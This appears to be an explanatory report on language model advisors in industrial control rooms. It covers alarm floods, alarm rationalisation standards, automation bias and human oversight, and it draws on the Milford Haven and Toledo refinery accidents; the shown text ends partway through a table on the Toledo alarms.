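# Language model advisors in industrial control rooms: operator overload and human oversight

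## Alarms, operators and language model advisors

A language model advisor is software that reads documents or live data from an industrial plant and gives the control room operator advice in ordinary sentences. It may find a procedure, explain a fault or recommend a next step, but the operator still decides what to do. Companies now offer such advisors to refineries, power plants and electricity grid control centres, where operators can receive more alarms than anyone can handle. An advisor takes some work off the operator but also creates some, because somebody has to check whether the advice is right.

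### The board operator's job

A small crew runs a large process plant from a control room. Each board operator sits at a console that shows the temperatures, pressures, levels and flows in one part of the plant. The operator can use the console to open valves, start pumps and change target values. Automatic controllers hold most of the readings steady. The operator watches them, makes adjustments and talks by radio to outside operators, who work among the equipment and do the manual jobs.

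One person's share of the plant can be large. At the refinery near Toledo, Ohio, where a fire killed two workers in 2022, a single board operator normally covered five process units and a flare, according to CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). (CSB is the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.)

An operator can't watch hundreds of readings at once, so the control system helps monitor them. In a boiler, for example, a sensor measures the temperature continuously, and engineers choose a setpoint, the value at which the operator should be alerted. Below the setpoint, the alarm signal is 0. When the temperature crosses it, the signal switches to 1, a chime sounds and a line flashes on the alarm list. The operator acknowledges the alarm, works out what is wrong and sends an instruction, such as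 cutting the fuel. A controller then moves the valve, the temperature returns to its normal range and the alarm clears. *A First-Out Alarm Detection Method via Association Rule Mining and Correlation Analysis* (Li and Cheng, 2023) describes this loop, in which a person has to act on the alarm. The alarm itself doesn't change anything in the boiler, though many plants also have automatic trips that shut equipment down at a more extreme value.

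The international standard on the subject, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), splits the operator's side of the loop into detecting, diagnosing and responding. Each of those steps can fail, as Chemical Engineering Progress' *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017) points out, with nuisance alarms and alarm floods among the reasons. For judging an advisor it helps to use four parts:

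- **Noticing:** seeing that something has changed and that it matters.
- **Diagnosing:** working out the cause.
- **Acting:** choosing a response and carrying it out in time.
- **Checking:** finding out whether a reading, a diagnosis or a piece of advice is right.

Operators have always checked things, for example by comparing two level gauges or asking someone outside to go and look. Checking is listed separately here because an advisor adds a new thing to check.

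### When alarms stop helping

Engineers use the word "alarm" more narrowly than most people do. In ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), a technical report from the International Society of Automation, an alarm is a sound or visual signal of a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A message that a pump has started, with nothing for anyone to do, fails that definition. The British guide on the subject, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), accordingly treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms. (EEMUA is the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, which owners and operators of industrial plants set up.)

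Real alarm lists are messier because modern control software makes it very easy to add alarms. CSB warns that this can fill a console with low-priority or irrelevant information when the plant is in trouble. To prevent this, plants use alarm rationalisation, a review in which every alarm must be justified.

A nuisance alarm is one that sounds needlessly, repeats itself or calls for no action. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, lists as examples alarms set off by normal operation, alarms that "chatter" (switch on and off rapidly) and alarms that come and go within moments. A nuisance alarm can be true. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false alarms, which are judged by what happened in the plant, from nuisance alarms, which are judged by their value to the operator.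 An operator who is deliberately filling a tank and watching the level rise learns nothing from the high-level alarm but still has to silence it.

Designers tolerate many needless alarms because missing an emergency would be worse. Long exposure to these alarms leads to alarm fatigue, in which operators respond more slowly or less often. According to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), when a console is noisy even in steady running, operators stop believing the alarms and habitually ignore them.

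An alarm flood is a period with more alarms than one operator can handle, and every one of them may be correct. Equipment in a plant is connected, so one fault spreads. Li and Cheng use a boiler as their example. The temperature jumps and sets off an alarm. The extra heat boils away water, which sets off a low-water alarm, and then the steam pressure changes and sets off a third. In a refinery, most faults have far more than three sensors downstream.

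Alarm fatigue builds up over weeks of ordinary running, whereas an alarm flood arrives in minutes. Removing nuisance alarms should help with both, but it will not stop a flood of true alarms. Somebody or something has to group those alarms by cause, and a language model advisor is attractive for this job.

Control rooms already have simpler forms of relief. Shelving lets an operator hide an alarm for a set time, after which it returns. Suppression, whether manual or through programmed logic, keeps an active alarm from being announced. Both can hide something important, and such tools take effort to use. Herdt and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators who could alter alarm setpoints sometimes missed more events and had the extra work of reconfiguring the alarms. In their own experiment, they used eye tracking to guess when a participant had already seen an alarm coming, then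 dimmed and muted that alarm. The 24 engineering students preferred this to a standard alarm but did not perform significantly better at the control task they were doing at the same time. This suggests that people can like a relief tool that does not measurably help them, though board operators may respond differently from students.

### How many alarms are too many

Most of the numbers come from three documents. The first is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), usually called ISA-18.2. The second is its international counterpart, IEC 62682, whose second edition (December 2022) includes some of the changes made in the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2. The third is EEMUA's guide, Publication 191, now in its fourth edition.

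For a quiet day, the IChemE Safety Centre, drawing on these documents, gives a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes and rates an average above two in that time as poor. It reasons that an operator needs around ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading turn round before they are ready for the next one.

By the usual convention, an alarm flood begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre counts it as over once the rate drops below five in 10 minutes. The threshold of 10 is a rule of thumb, and the CSB notes that the real limit varies with the process, the site and the person. At that rate, an operator has about one minute for each alarm, a tenth of the time that the ordinary target allows.

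ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. Over 30 days, 1% is 7.2 hours. As CSB points out, a plant could therefore have a seven-hour flood every month, all in one operator's shift, and still meet the target. CSB asked ISA to add targets for the duration and peak of individual floods. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) reports that ISA intends to make the change and has supplied a timetable. ISA has also announced that its alarm committee is starting a third revision of the standard.

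For the period after a major upset, EEMUA's guide gives a rougher scale, which CSB quotes from an earlier edition. Between 20 and 100 alarms in 10 minutes is "hard to cope with". More than 100, which leaves the operator less than six seconds for each, is "definitely excessive", and the operator will very likely give up on the alarm system.

Operations outside the process industries also miss these targets. Lloyd's Register's *Alarm management volume 2* covers 11 ships over about 48,000 hours and more than 40 million alarm-related events. It reports too many alarms during upsets and an overwhelming number of nuisance alarms.

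### What a language model does

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next piece and adjusting it when it predicts badly. They then train it further to give useful answers. A model learns a great deal from this training, including a lot of chemical engineering, and current models can work through a problem in steps.

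The same training explains why a model can produce falsehoods fluently. The model learns to produce likely text, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one, especially on subjects the training text barely covered. For example, the number of a drain valve at one refinery may never have appeared in that text. If an operator asks for it, the model can reply in a confident sentence with a number in the right format, even if no valve has that number. A human colleague who is guessing will often hesitate or say so, but the model's wording may give no sign that the answer is a guess.

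Developers reduce these errors by giving the model the plant's own documents and data, letting it run calculations and training it to admit uncertainty. The model can still misread a document or draw the wrong conclusion from good data. Operators learn the few ways a high-temperature alarm usually goes wrong, such as a failed sensor or a bad setpoint, but an advisor's mistake can be anywhere in a paragraph that reads well throughout.

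### Three kinds of advisor

Products that look alike on screen can do very different jobs, and they differ mainly in how hard they are to check.

Some advisors find documents. When the operator asks what to do about low water in the boiler, the advisor brings up the relevant procedure. This helps the operator act faster and may help a little with diagnosis, but it doesn't help them notice the problem, since they have to know about it before they can ask. If the advisor shows the original page, the operator can fairly easily check that the procedure is current and applies to this boiler. If it gives only a summary, the operator has to find the page to check it. During an alarm flood, the operator may not have time to type a question.

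**Some advisors explain a diagnosis made by other software.** A separate program, such as a statistical detector or a physical model of the plant, identifies the problem, and the language model puts the result into words. Li and Cheng's method could be used in such a program. It searches old alarm records for alarms that regularly come first and for those that follow, so that a console could display the high boiler temperature and leave out the rest. Software like this can reduce the work of noticing problems as well as diagnosing them, because it can monitor every signal at once. But the operator now has to check both whether the software's diagnosis is right and whether the language model's explanation matches it. A clear explanation can also make a weak diagnosis sound better than it is.

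An advisor that diagnoses and recommends by itself reads the alarms and the data, names a cause and proposes an action. The idea is older than language models. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford, 2019) describes ISA guidance on an extra layer of logic that would analyse an abnormal situation and recommend a response. Engineers can test such fixed logic before it goes into service, at least for the cases they thought of. The appeal of a language model is that it can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but nobody has tested its responses to those situations in advance.

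This last kind could take the most work off the operator, from noticing a problem through to choosing an action, but it is also the hardest to check. Suppose it attributes the three boiler alarms to too much fuel and recommends cutting the burners back. A failed feedwater pump could also leave the boiler hot and short of water. To tell the two apart, the operator has to check the feedwater flow, which takes a glance if the reading is on the screen but a radio call and several minutes if the flow meter is suspect. The operator also has to think of the pump in the first place, which is a good part of the diagnosis the advisor was supposed to do. The advisor's conclusion would be much easier to check if it came with the one reading most likely to prove it wrong.

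An operator takes roughly half a minute to read a hundred-word paragraph of advice. This saves time if the paragraph correctly replaces fifty alarms, but wastes it if the operator then has to go through those alarms to check the advice. The usual alarm figures count alarms per operator and exclude time spent reading and checking advice, so a plant could report a better alarm rate while its operators were busier than before.

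### Automation bias and what oversight takes

Operators can save effort by accepting an advisor's output without checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own checking, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the aid did not report it. If the advisor does not mention a broken feedwater pump, for example, nobody looks at the pump. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice, such as cutting back the burners while the pump stays broken.

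Alarm fatigue makes people ignore a signal that is usually worthless. Automation bias is close to the reverse, because it makes people accept a signal that is usually right. So improving the advisor does not automatically improve supervision. If one recommendation in fifty is wrong, an operator who checks them all will, on average, do 49 checks that find nothing for each one that finds an error. Those 49 will feel a lot like nuisance alarms, and operators will very likely start skipping checks.

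Human oversight here means a person's real ability to notice that a system or its advice is wrong and to change the outcome. It requires information, time, skill and authority. The information must come from a source other than the advisor, or the operator cannot use it to check the advice. The operator must have enough time during an upset, when time is shortest. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls for alarm systems that "accommodate human capabilities and limitations", and there seems to be no reason to hold advice on the same console to a lower standard. Operators build skill largely by diagnosing faults, so an advisor that does most of the diagnosing may erode their ability to catch its errors. Operators also need the authority to reject the advice or shut the unit down without first having to persuade anyone. After the Toledo fire,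 CSB recommended that the refinery give its employees clear authority to stop unsafe work, with particular emphasis on alarm floods.

An operator who lacks any one of these can still click "accept", and the decision will be recorded as approved by a human. The practical test of an advisor in a real control room is whether it removes more work than checking its advice adds. This test is hardest to pass during an alarm flood.

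## The 1994 Milford Haven explosion and the practice of alarm rationalisation

Much of today's alarm management goes back to an alarm flood that ended in an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The British investigation led to the first widely used guide on alarm systems. Plants now review each alarm before it can reach an operator, and a language model advisor's messages would be hard to get through the same review.

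### The explosion

Lightning during a morning storm upset several process units, and the operators tried to keep the plant running. In one unit, a control valve had shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not leave by its normal route, so it escaped through the pressure relief pipes towards the flare, which burns unwanted gas. The knock-out drum, which catches liquid before it reaches the flare, overfilled. A pipe beyond the drum broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded. Nobody died, but the repairs cost about £48 million and the worst-hit area lost four months of production, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a guide by a former HSE inspector.

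The operators had faced what HSE calls a "barrage of alarms" for five hours. For much of that time, a new alarm arrived every two or three seconds. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they split the work evenly, each had about five seconds per alarm.

Sorting the alarms by priority would not have helped much. Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (2002) reports that 87% of them had the same "high" priority. The system had 2,040 alarms, so roughly 1,775 were high priority, many of them only for information. Several operators missed the liquid building up in the drum.

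Alarms were only one of the causes. HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and screens that gave no overview of the process. It adds that the unit should have been shut down. Even a perfect alarm system would not have opened the stuck valve. An advisor would not have detected the fault from the valve's position alone, because the control system would have given it the same false "open" reading it gave the operators. It would have had to compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out, as the operators also needed to do.

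The investigators recommended that plants make safety-critical alarms easy to tell from the rest and limit alarms to the number an operator can monitor. They also recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator responding to a control system alarm. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, drew the lesson that a critical high level in the drum should promptly start the removal of liquid, fast enough to prevent an overfill.

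As a rule of thumb, designers who claim that an alarm and its operator together fail less than once in ten demands must treat the combination as a safety-related system and meet a formal reliability standard, according to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*. They can therefore count on an ordinary alarm and its operator to work at most nine times in ten. Adding a language model advisor might improve on that, but a plant would need the same kind of evidence before relying on the improvement.

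### From one refinery to international standards

HSE paid for a survey of 15 chemical and power plants and 96 control room operators to find out whether Milford Haven was unusual. Bransby and Jenkinson (1997), in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, reported significant shortcomings at some of the plants. They also found practical remedies that had already worked at operating sites, provided managers committed engineers and operators to the work. The full survey report, published in 1998, concluded that the refinery's problems were widespread and preventable.

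That same year, there was an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia. During an earlier incident there, Esso's investigators had counted 8,500 alarms in a single 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

EEMUA published the first edition of its Publication 191 in 1999, with input from HSE. In the United States, ISA rebuilt its alarm committee in 2003 and published ISA-18.2 in 2009. That standard builds on the EEMUA guide, according to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). The international version, IEC 62682, came out in October 2014. The latest edition of Publication 191 adds material on remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). It also lists eight accidents, from Milford Haven to the 2022 fire at Toledo.

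### How a rationalisation works

The site first writes an alarm philosophy, a document that defines what counts as an alarm, how many priority levels there are, how to assign them and who may approve a change. Without it, two teams could easily rank the same alarm differently.

Next, managers put together a team, usually with a board operator, a process engineer and a control engineer, and someone collects the alarm records. The team works through the alarms one by one, first deciding whether each should exist. A signal that calls for no action goes into a log or onto a display instead.

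For each alarm it keeps, the team writes down the likely causes, the consequence if nobody acts, and the response. "Start the pump-out and find the source of the liquid" is a much better response than "Investigate", which leaves the operator to work out what to do during an upset. The team then estimates the time between the alarm and the consequence.

An alarm's priority normally depends on how bad the consequence is and how soon it will arrive. A common method is to plot the two on a grid, which is only useful if it spreads the alarms across the priority levels. Milford Haven had five levels, from "emergency" down to "no action", but 87% of its alarms were in the second, "high".

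The setpoint must leave the operator enough time to respond. In an example with invented figures, a flare drum like the one at Milford Haven has a high-level alarm, and liquid starts to carry over into the flare line when the drum is 90% full. In what the team considers the realistic worst case, the level rises by one percentage point a minute. The operator needs two minutes to notice the alarm, three to compare a second gauge and ten to have someone outside start the pump. The team adds a five-minute margin to those 15 minutes, so it sets the alarm at 70%, 20 minutes before carry-over.

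Setpoint = limit − rate of rise × (response time + margin) = 90 − 1 × (15 + 5) = 70%

The drum normally runs between 20% and 40% full, so an alarm at 70% will not sound in normal operation. But if the level could rise by three percentage points a minute, the same calculation would give 90 − 60 = 30%, which is inside the normal range, and the alarm would often sound in normal operation. No setpoint would both give the operator enough time and avoid nuisance alarms, so the team should ask for a pump that starts automatically, as IChemE recommended after the accident.

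Everything goes into a master alarm database, and any later change needs formal approval. Engineers also audit the system periodically by testing alarms, looking for setpoints that no longer match the database and counting the alarms that operators receive. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests tracking standing alarms, which stay active for long periods, and critical alarms per operator hour.

### Ways to quieten an alarm

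Even a justified alarm can be a nuisance. Liquid in a drum moves about, so a level close to a 70% setpoint could cross it dozens of times in an hour. Engineers can add a deadband, so that the alarm sounds at 70% but clears only when the level has dropped to 67%. If the deadband is too wide, the alarm stays on long after the problem has passed, and until it clears, it can't sound again if the level rises a second time.

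A time delay, or de-bounce timer, keeps brief spikes from triggering an alarm. For example, the alarm might sound only after the level has been above 70% for ten seconds. That delay matters little on a drum that takes 20 minutes to fill, but on a compressor, where pressure can become dangerous within seconds, it could leave the operator no time to respond.

Some alarms are useful only in certain conditions. A low-flow alarm, for example, serves no purpose when the pump is switched off. State-based alarming turns alarms on and off, or moves their setpoints, according to what the equipment is doing. It fails when the control system has the wrong state. At Milford Haven the control system showed a shut valve as open, and any logic that relied on this signal would have chosen the wrong set of alarms.

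Logical suppression goes further and hides alarms that follow from another alarm. When a compressor trips, low flow and low discharge pressure are bound to follow, so the console can show only the trip. This is the main defence against alarm floods, but it can hide a second fault that happens at the same time. If a pipe also breaks downstream, the logic suppresses the low-pressure alarm that would have revealed the break.

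Shelving covers cases that the engineers did not foresee, such as a broken sensor that sets off an alarm every minute until someone repairs it. But the problem that the alarm is meant to detect can occur while the alarm is hidden, and the next shift may not know that it is shelved. Plants therefore restrict which alarms an operator may shelve and for how long, and they keep a visible list of shelved alarms.

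All of these techniques depend on engineers guessing in advance which information the operator can do without, and other people can review that guess. An advisor that condenses fifty alarms into one paragraph does much the same thing as logical suppression, because most of the fifty drop out of the operator's attention. But nobody approved the rule for selecting which alarms to leave out, and the selection may differ next time.

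### An alarm and an advisor's message on the same form

The table applies the whole review to the flare drum alarm and then to a message that an advisor might give, "Feed pump P-101 probably failing, reduce feed". The pump, which is invented, supplies oil to a furnace and has a spare beside it.

| Field | High level in the flare drum | "Feed pump P-101 probably failing, reduce feed" |
|---|---|---|
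| Justification | The operator must empty the drum | The operator must act, but the pump may already have its own alarms |
| Cause | Liquid coming from a process unit, or a stopped pump-out | Missing: a worn bearing, a blocked strainer and a bad flow meter all fit |
| Consequence | Liquid enters the flare line and may break it | Engineers can fill this in beforehand: loss of feed and overheated furnace tubes |
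| Response | Start the pump-out, find the source and stop it | Partly there: "reduce feed", without an amount |
| Time available | 20 minutes | Missing: could be minutes or weeks |
| Priority | High | Impossible to assign without a time |
| Setpoint | 70%, clearing at 67%, after a ten-second delay | Missing: "probably" is not a number |
| Documentation | An entry in the master alarm database | The plant can save the message, the data and the model version |
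| Audit | Simulate a high level and see whether the alarm sounds | Compare many messages with what mechanics later found |

The message looks reasonable, and an experienced colleague might say the same thing, but its most important omission is the cause, because the right response depends on it. If a strainer is blocked, reducing the feed may protect the pump until someone can clean it. If a bearing is worn, starting the spare pump is probably better. If the flow meter is wrong, the pump is fine and cutting the feed will disturb a healthy furnace, which can overheat its tubes if the burners aren't turned down too. The operator still has to find the cause without help from the message.

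The missing time limit also matters because an operator in an alarm flood needs to know whether the message can wait. A bearing can wear for weeks, but a pump that has lost its supply of liquid can wreck itself in minutes. Without a time limit, the safe choice is to treat the message as urgent, which takes attention from alarms that really are urgent.

An advisor's closest equivalent to a setpoint is the confidence level at which it gives the warning. Suppose this is 70%. To test it, engineers would collect 100 such warnings and check whether the pumps were failing in about 70 of them. If P-101 starts to fail about once a year, collecting 100 warnings about P-101 alone would take some 70 years. A site with 200 similar pumps could collect them in a few months, but somebody would have to inspect the pump after every warning and record the result so that engineers could tell how often "probably"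 was right.

A message about a malfunction that calls for a timely response fits the ordinary definition of an alarm, so the plant can't avoid these requirements by calling the message a prompt or an alert.

A better solution is to review the messages beforehand. The rationalisation team could write one for each likely failure, such as "P-101 may be losing suction. If inlet pressure is below normal, start the spare within five minutes." The advisor would choose from the list and fill in the current readings. This completes most of the form and gives the operator something quick to check. It also gives up much of the appeal of a language model, which can deal with faults nobody listed. A site could still allow free-form answers to questions that are not urgent, when an operator or engineer has time to check them.

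### What rationalisation achieves, and where it disappoints

The most useful evidence on results comes from the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a research group that Honeywell and several oil and chemical companies formed in 1995. Control Global's *ASM Alarm Management Guidelines and ISA-18.2* describes a 2005 study by Reising and Montgomery of the consortium members' sites. Some plants reached the average alarm rates that the EEMUA guide recommends, so the targets are realistic, but most did not, and some missed them by a factor of ten or more. The members had joined a consortium on this problem, so ordinary plants were probably no better.

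Vendors report much larger successes. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) reports a claim by Emerson, which sells control systems, that its software helped cut alarm volumes by more than 95% at the Petromidia refinery. No independent study supports this figure. It is plausible, since a few chattering alarms can produce a large share of the total, and Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) describes the project as partly an effort to reduce nuisance alarms. But a percentage means little without the starting point. A 95% cut would take a console from 20 alarms in ten minutes to one, which is about right for a quiet day, or from 400 to 20, which is still a flood. Hiding important alarms would also increase the percentage cut.

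The work also takes a lot of staff time. A team of five spending ten minutes on each of the 2,040 alarms at Milford Haven would need 340 hours of meetings, or 1,700 person-hours. The team is usually made up of the experienced operators and engineers the plant can least spare. Chemical Processing's *Pick the Real Culprit* reported in 2015 that complying with the standards was straining chemical makers' staff and technical resources.

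The results of rationalisation decay as projects add equipment with its own alarms, temporary setpoints become permanent, and engineers who knew why an alarm existed retire. Yokogawa's *Why Manage Alarms?* quotes John Wilkinson and Debbie Lucas of HSE, who argued that one review is never enough and that a site should keep improving its alarms as it would its quality control. Software can slow the decay. By 2002 Honeywell was selling a program that compared the alarms in a live control system with the master database, reported differences and could restore the approved settings.

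Alarm floods are the hardest problem to fix, because alarms are reviewed one at a time. If a power failure sets off 60 justified alarms, all 60 pass the review and still sound together. Guy (2016), in *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, compared three standards and two companies to find ways of managing floods while they happen. Grouping and suppression can help, but only for combinations of faults that the engineers anticipated. Milford Haven's owners installed suppression software in 1995 when they rebuilt. It is hard to tell how well the software worked, because Process Engineering's article on it relies largely on suppliers and gives no later alarm rate to compare with the 1994 rate of one every two or three seconds.

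A live advisor might therefore help by recognising a combination that nobody programmed, but this is a weak reason to use one as a substitute for rationalisation. An advisor that reads 2,040 badly chosen alarms starts with the same poor information as the operator. To give useful advice, it would also need the causes and responses recorded on the form for each good alarm.

### Language models away from the console

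A language model can also help with alarm management in the office, where nobody has to act within minutes. The simplest job is searching old alarm records. Santoso, Wijaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Logs to Insights in the Pulp & Paper Industry*, using records from a paper mill. Two of the four researchers worked for the Indonesian arm of Yokogawa, a control system vendor, which supplied the data. The 15 half-hour files held 16,843 alarms, about 37 a minute.

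An engineer types a request such as "List alarms from domain 2". The model turns it into a filter with separate fields for the area, the time, the equipment and the type of record. Ordinary software then uses the filter to search the records. This division of work is sensible because the model doesn't have to recall or generate any alarms itself.

The researchers wrote 30 requests and the correct filter for each. The best of three small models got 24 exactly right, the second 23 and the third 18. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so a plant that built the same tool now should expect better results. One of the test requests was also flawed. It asked for events between 1pm and 3pm without giving a date, but the filter marked as correct specified 1 July 2024, so a model could match it only by guessing the day.

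The researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate the filters, and it gave the best model 9.8 out of 10 for correctness even though six of that model's 30 filters did not match. The researchers' own rating was 9.0. Some of the mismatches may have been harmless, but even a small error can mislead the engineer. If the model puts the wrong hour into the filter, the engineer gets a list of real alarms from the wrong period. If no records fit the wrong filter, the tool replies that it found nothing, and the engineer may conclude that nothing happened. Showing the filter next to the results would let the engineer catch most of these errors in a few seconds.

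Models can also summarise alarms. In cloud computing, *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system that first removes noise from the alerts about a company's servers. More than a dozen critical alerts may remain, so a language model then looks up internal documents and old incident reports and writes a short explanation with a likely location and remedy. Plants would do well to follow the same order and remove needless alarms before summarising the rest. But a server fault differs from a fault in a physical process, and engineers can often reverse a bad software change.

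Deciding when to raise an alarm is harder. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a prototype that monitors the condition of machines. In 20 tests with mostly healthy signals, the prototype raised one false alarm and one redundant one. On a separate set of cases labelled by analysts, 75% of its alarms were meaningful. The paper reports that both results are better than those of existing systems but notes that a direct comparison is difficult.

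With one false alarm in 20 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fraction of 1% to about 25%. Even at 5%, a site that checked 200 healthy machines a day would get ten false alarms. A maintenance analyst might be able to review that many, but a board operator should not have to. The paper also notes that the number of false alarms would rise if the system ran for longer on healthy data.

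None of these three tests had a model draft a rationalisation record, the office task where it would save the most time. A model could probably write reasonable first drafts of the cause, consequence and response from drawings, procedures and old records. The team itself would have to work out the time available, because that depends on the size of the drum and how fast the people outside can act, and a plausible but wrong number would lead to a wrong setpoint.

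The rationalisation team would also check the draft, and they are in a much better position to do so than an operator during an upset. They can consult the drawings and leave a doubtful alarm until the next day. They can still get careless, especially after approving a few hundred good drafts in a row, and a mistake they miss will stay in the control system until an audit or an upset exposes it. A cautious site could start by using a model to find duplicate alarms, alarms without a written response and setpoints that differ from the database. A person can confirm each finding by looking at one or two records.

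## The 2022 Toledo refinery fire and what an advisor could have done

On 20 September 2022, a cloud of naphtha vapour caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, after board operators had worked through nearly 12 hours of alarm flood. The fire killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, and the day's events cost about $597 million in damage and loss of use. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reconstructed the day almost minute by minute, which makes it a good record for testing an advisor. The control room had no language model advisor, so anything said about one here is conjecture.

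### How naphtha got into the fuel gas

The refinery's crude tower heated crude oil and separated it into products. One of the lightest was naphtha, a very flammable liquid that collected in the tower's overhead drum. From there it normally flowed to a hydrotreater, which removed sulphur, and to the coker gas plant. A line to storage was kept in reserve. In the coker gas plant's tall absorber tower, naphtha washed sulphur compounds out of gas. The cleaned gas went to the fuel gas drum, which fed furnaces and boilers across the refinery and was supposed to contain very little liquid.

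The trouble started the evening before, when too much water collected in the overhead drum. The refinery had recently fitted a new water gauge, which read 69% when water spilled over into the naphtha. The old gauge would have read 100%, and nobody had told the operators about the difference. Overnight the water upset the coker gas plant, which then sent surges of liquid towards the hydrotreater.

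Shortly after 7 a.m., a relief valve there began opening and slamming shut so hard that the pipes shook. An outside operator warned on the radio that "it's going to tear something up". At 7:48 the outside operators asked to bypass the equipment. The refinery coordinator, who runs the control room, agreed at 7:55, but a leak had started a minute earlier and the operators could no longer reach the bypass valve. At 8:12 a small branch pipe broke off. About 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped but did not catch fire, and the refinery shut the hydrotreater down.

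With the hydrotreater down, operators also had to bypass the coker gas plant. They closed the valve that supplied it with naphtha and fully opened a line that carried gas straight to the fuel gas drum. But the absorber tower's gas inlet stayed open, so if liquid filled the tower up to that inlet, it could flow through the bypass line into the fuel gas drum.

The crude tower kept running, although its naphtha could now go only to storage. Its pressure exceeded the lowest relief valve setting 11 times during the day shift, and its high-pressure alarm stayed on for about eight hours. Between 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers discussed shutting down the crude unit or putting it into circulation, a holding mode in which oil keeps moving through the hot unit but no fresh crude enters. They chose neither. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it. The CSB found no evidence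 that the agreed actions were passed on to the night shift's board operators.

Two board operators took over consoles that one person normally ran. One had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, and the other, who had six years' experience, had come in to help. At 4:56 p.m. a board operator began cutting the light crude to reduce the amount of naphtha, and heavy crude automatically replaced the light. The sudden change reached the tower about 40 minutes later and overheated it. A surge of vapour then condensed into the overhead drum, where the level rose from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes.

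An overflow there could have sent liquid into a compressor and shut down another unit. One operator suggested sending the naphtha to the bypassed coker gas plant because, as the operator later told investigators, "we can store the feed in there". Neither of them knew that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the absorber tower.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:41 | A board operator opens the naphtha valve to the absorber tower |
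| 5:53 | Two high-level alarms sound for the tower |
| 6:06 | A board operator shelves both alarms |
| 6:09 | Naphtha starts running into the fuel gas drum |
| 6:10 | The drum's high-level alarms sound |
| 6:15 | The drum's high-high alarm sounds |
| 6:17 | Outside operators, answering a radio call, start draining the drum |
| 6:20 | Naphtha reaches the crude unit's furnace, which gives off black smoke |
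| 6:27 | The refinery coordinator orders the whole refinery to shut down |
| 6:32 | The two brothers open small valves that release liquid onto the ground |
| 6:38 | They open a larger valve on the side of the drum |
| 6:46 | The vapour ignites |
| 7:04 | A board operator closes the naphtha valve |

The radio call came at 6:16 according to CSB's timeline and at 6:17 according to its chapter on alarms, so the response to the first drum alarm took six or seven minutes. The board operator then told the crew to drain the drum as fast as they could. Draining through the closed pipe to the flare could not keep up, because the pipe could carry about 9,800 barrels a day and more than 18,700 were flowing towards the drum. Somebody had to stop the flow, but the valve stayed open for 83 minutes, including 18 minutes after the fire started.

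The crew also misjudged what they were draining. Liquid in that drum was usually a mixture of water and amine, a chemical that removes hydrogen sulphide from gas. The mixture can give off toxic gas but does not burn. Several workers told the CSB they had assumed the liquid was amine again, and the brothers may have thought so too.

### 3,712 alarms in 12 hours

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. the console received 3,712 alarms, or one every 12 seconds on average. From 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. there were only two 10-minute periods with fewer than 10 alarms. During the night shift the rate ranged from 24 to 281 alarms per 10 minutes. At the peak, an alarm arrived about every two seconds, slightly faster than in the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven.

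The high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum had a high priority and its own colour, but it was one of 55 alarms that arrived between 6:10 and 6:17 p.m. A board operator recalled "feeling very overwhelmed" then, with almost every controller in manual and alarms still coming in. The CSB concludes that the flood of alarms probably delayed the response. It also thinks that with fewer alarms the operators might have found the source of the liquid and closed the valve, though nobody can know that.

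Between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m., the most frequent alarm was "High Flow from Coker Gas Plant to Fuel Gas Mix Drum". It was also the best clue, because it described the route the naphtha was taking. At 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

The clue is easier to see in hindsight. The meter was meant to measure gas, and operators had fully opened the bypass line that morning, so a high flow of gas might have seemed normal. An alarm that repeats every three seconds also looks like the chattering alarms that operators learn to ignore.

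CSB reports 765 alarms in those 75 minutes from 203 tags (labels for individual measurements or devices in the control system). Six of the tags produced 47.2% of the alarms. The rates in this table are calculated from CSB's totals and are not its own figures.

| Change to the alarms | Alarms left | Alarms per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 765 | 102 |
| Delete the six most frequent tags | 404 | 54 |
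| Announce those six tags once each | 410 | 55 |
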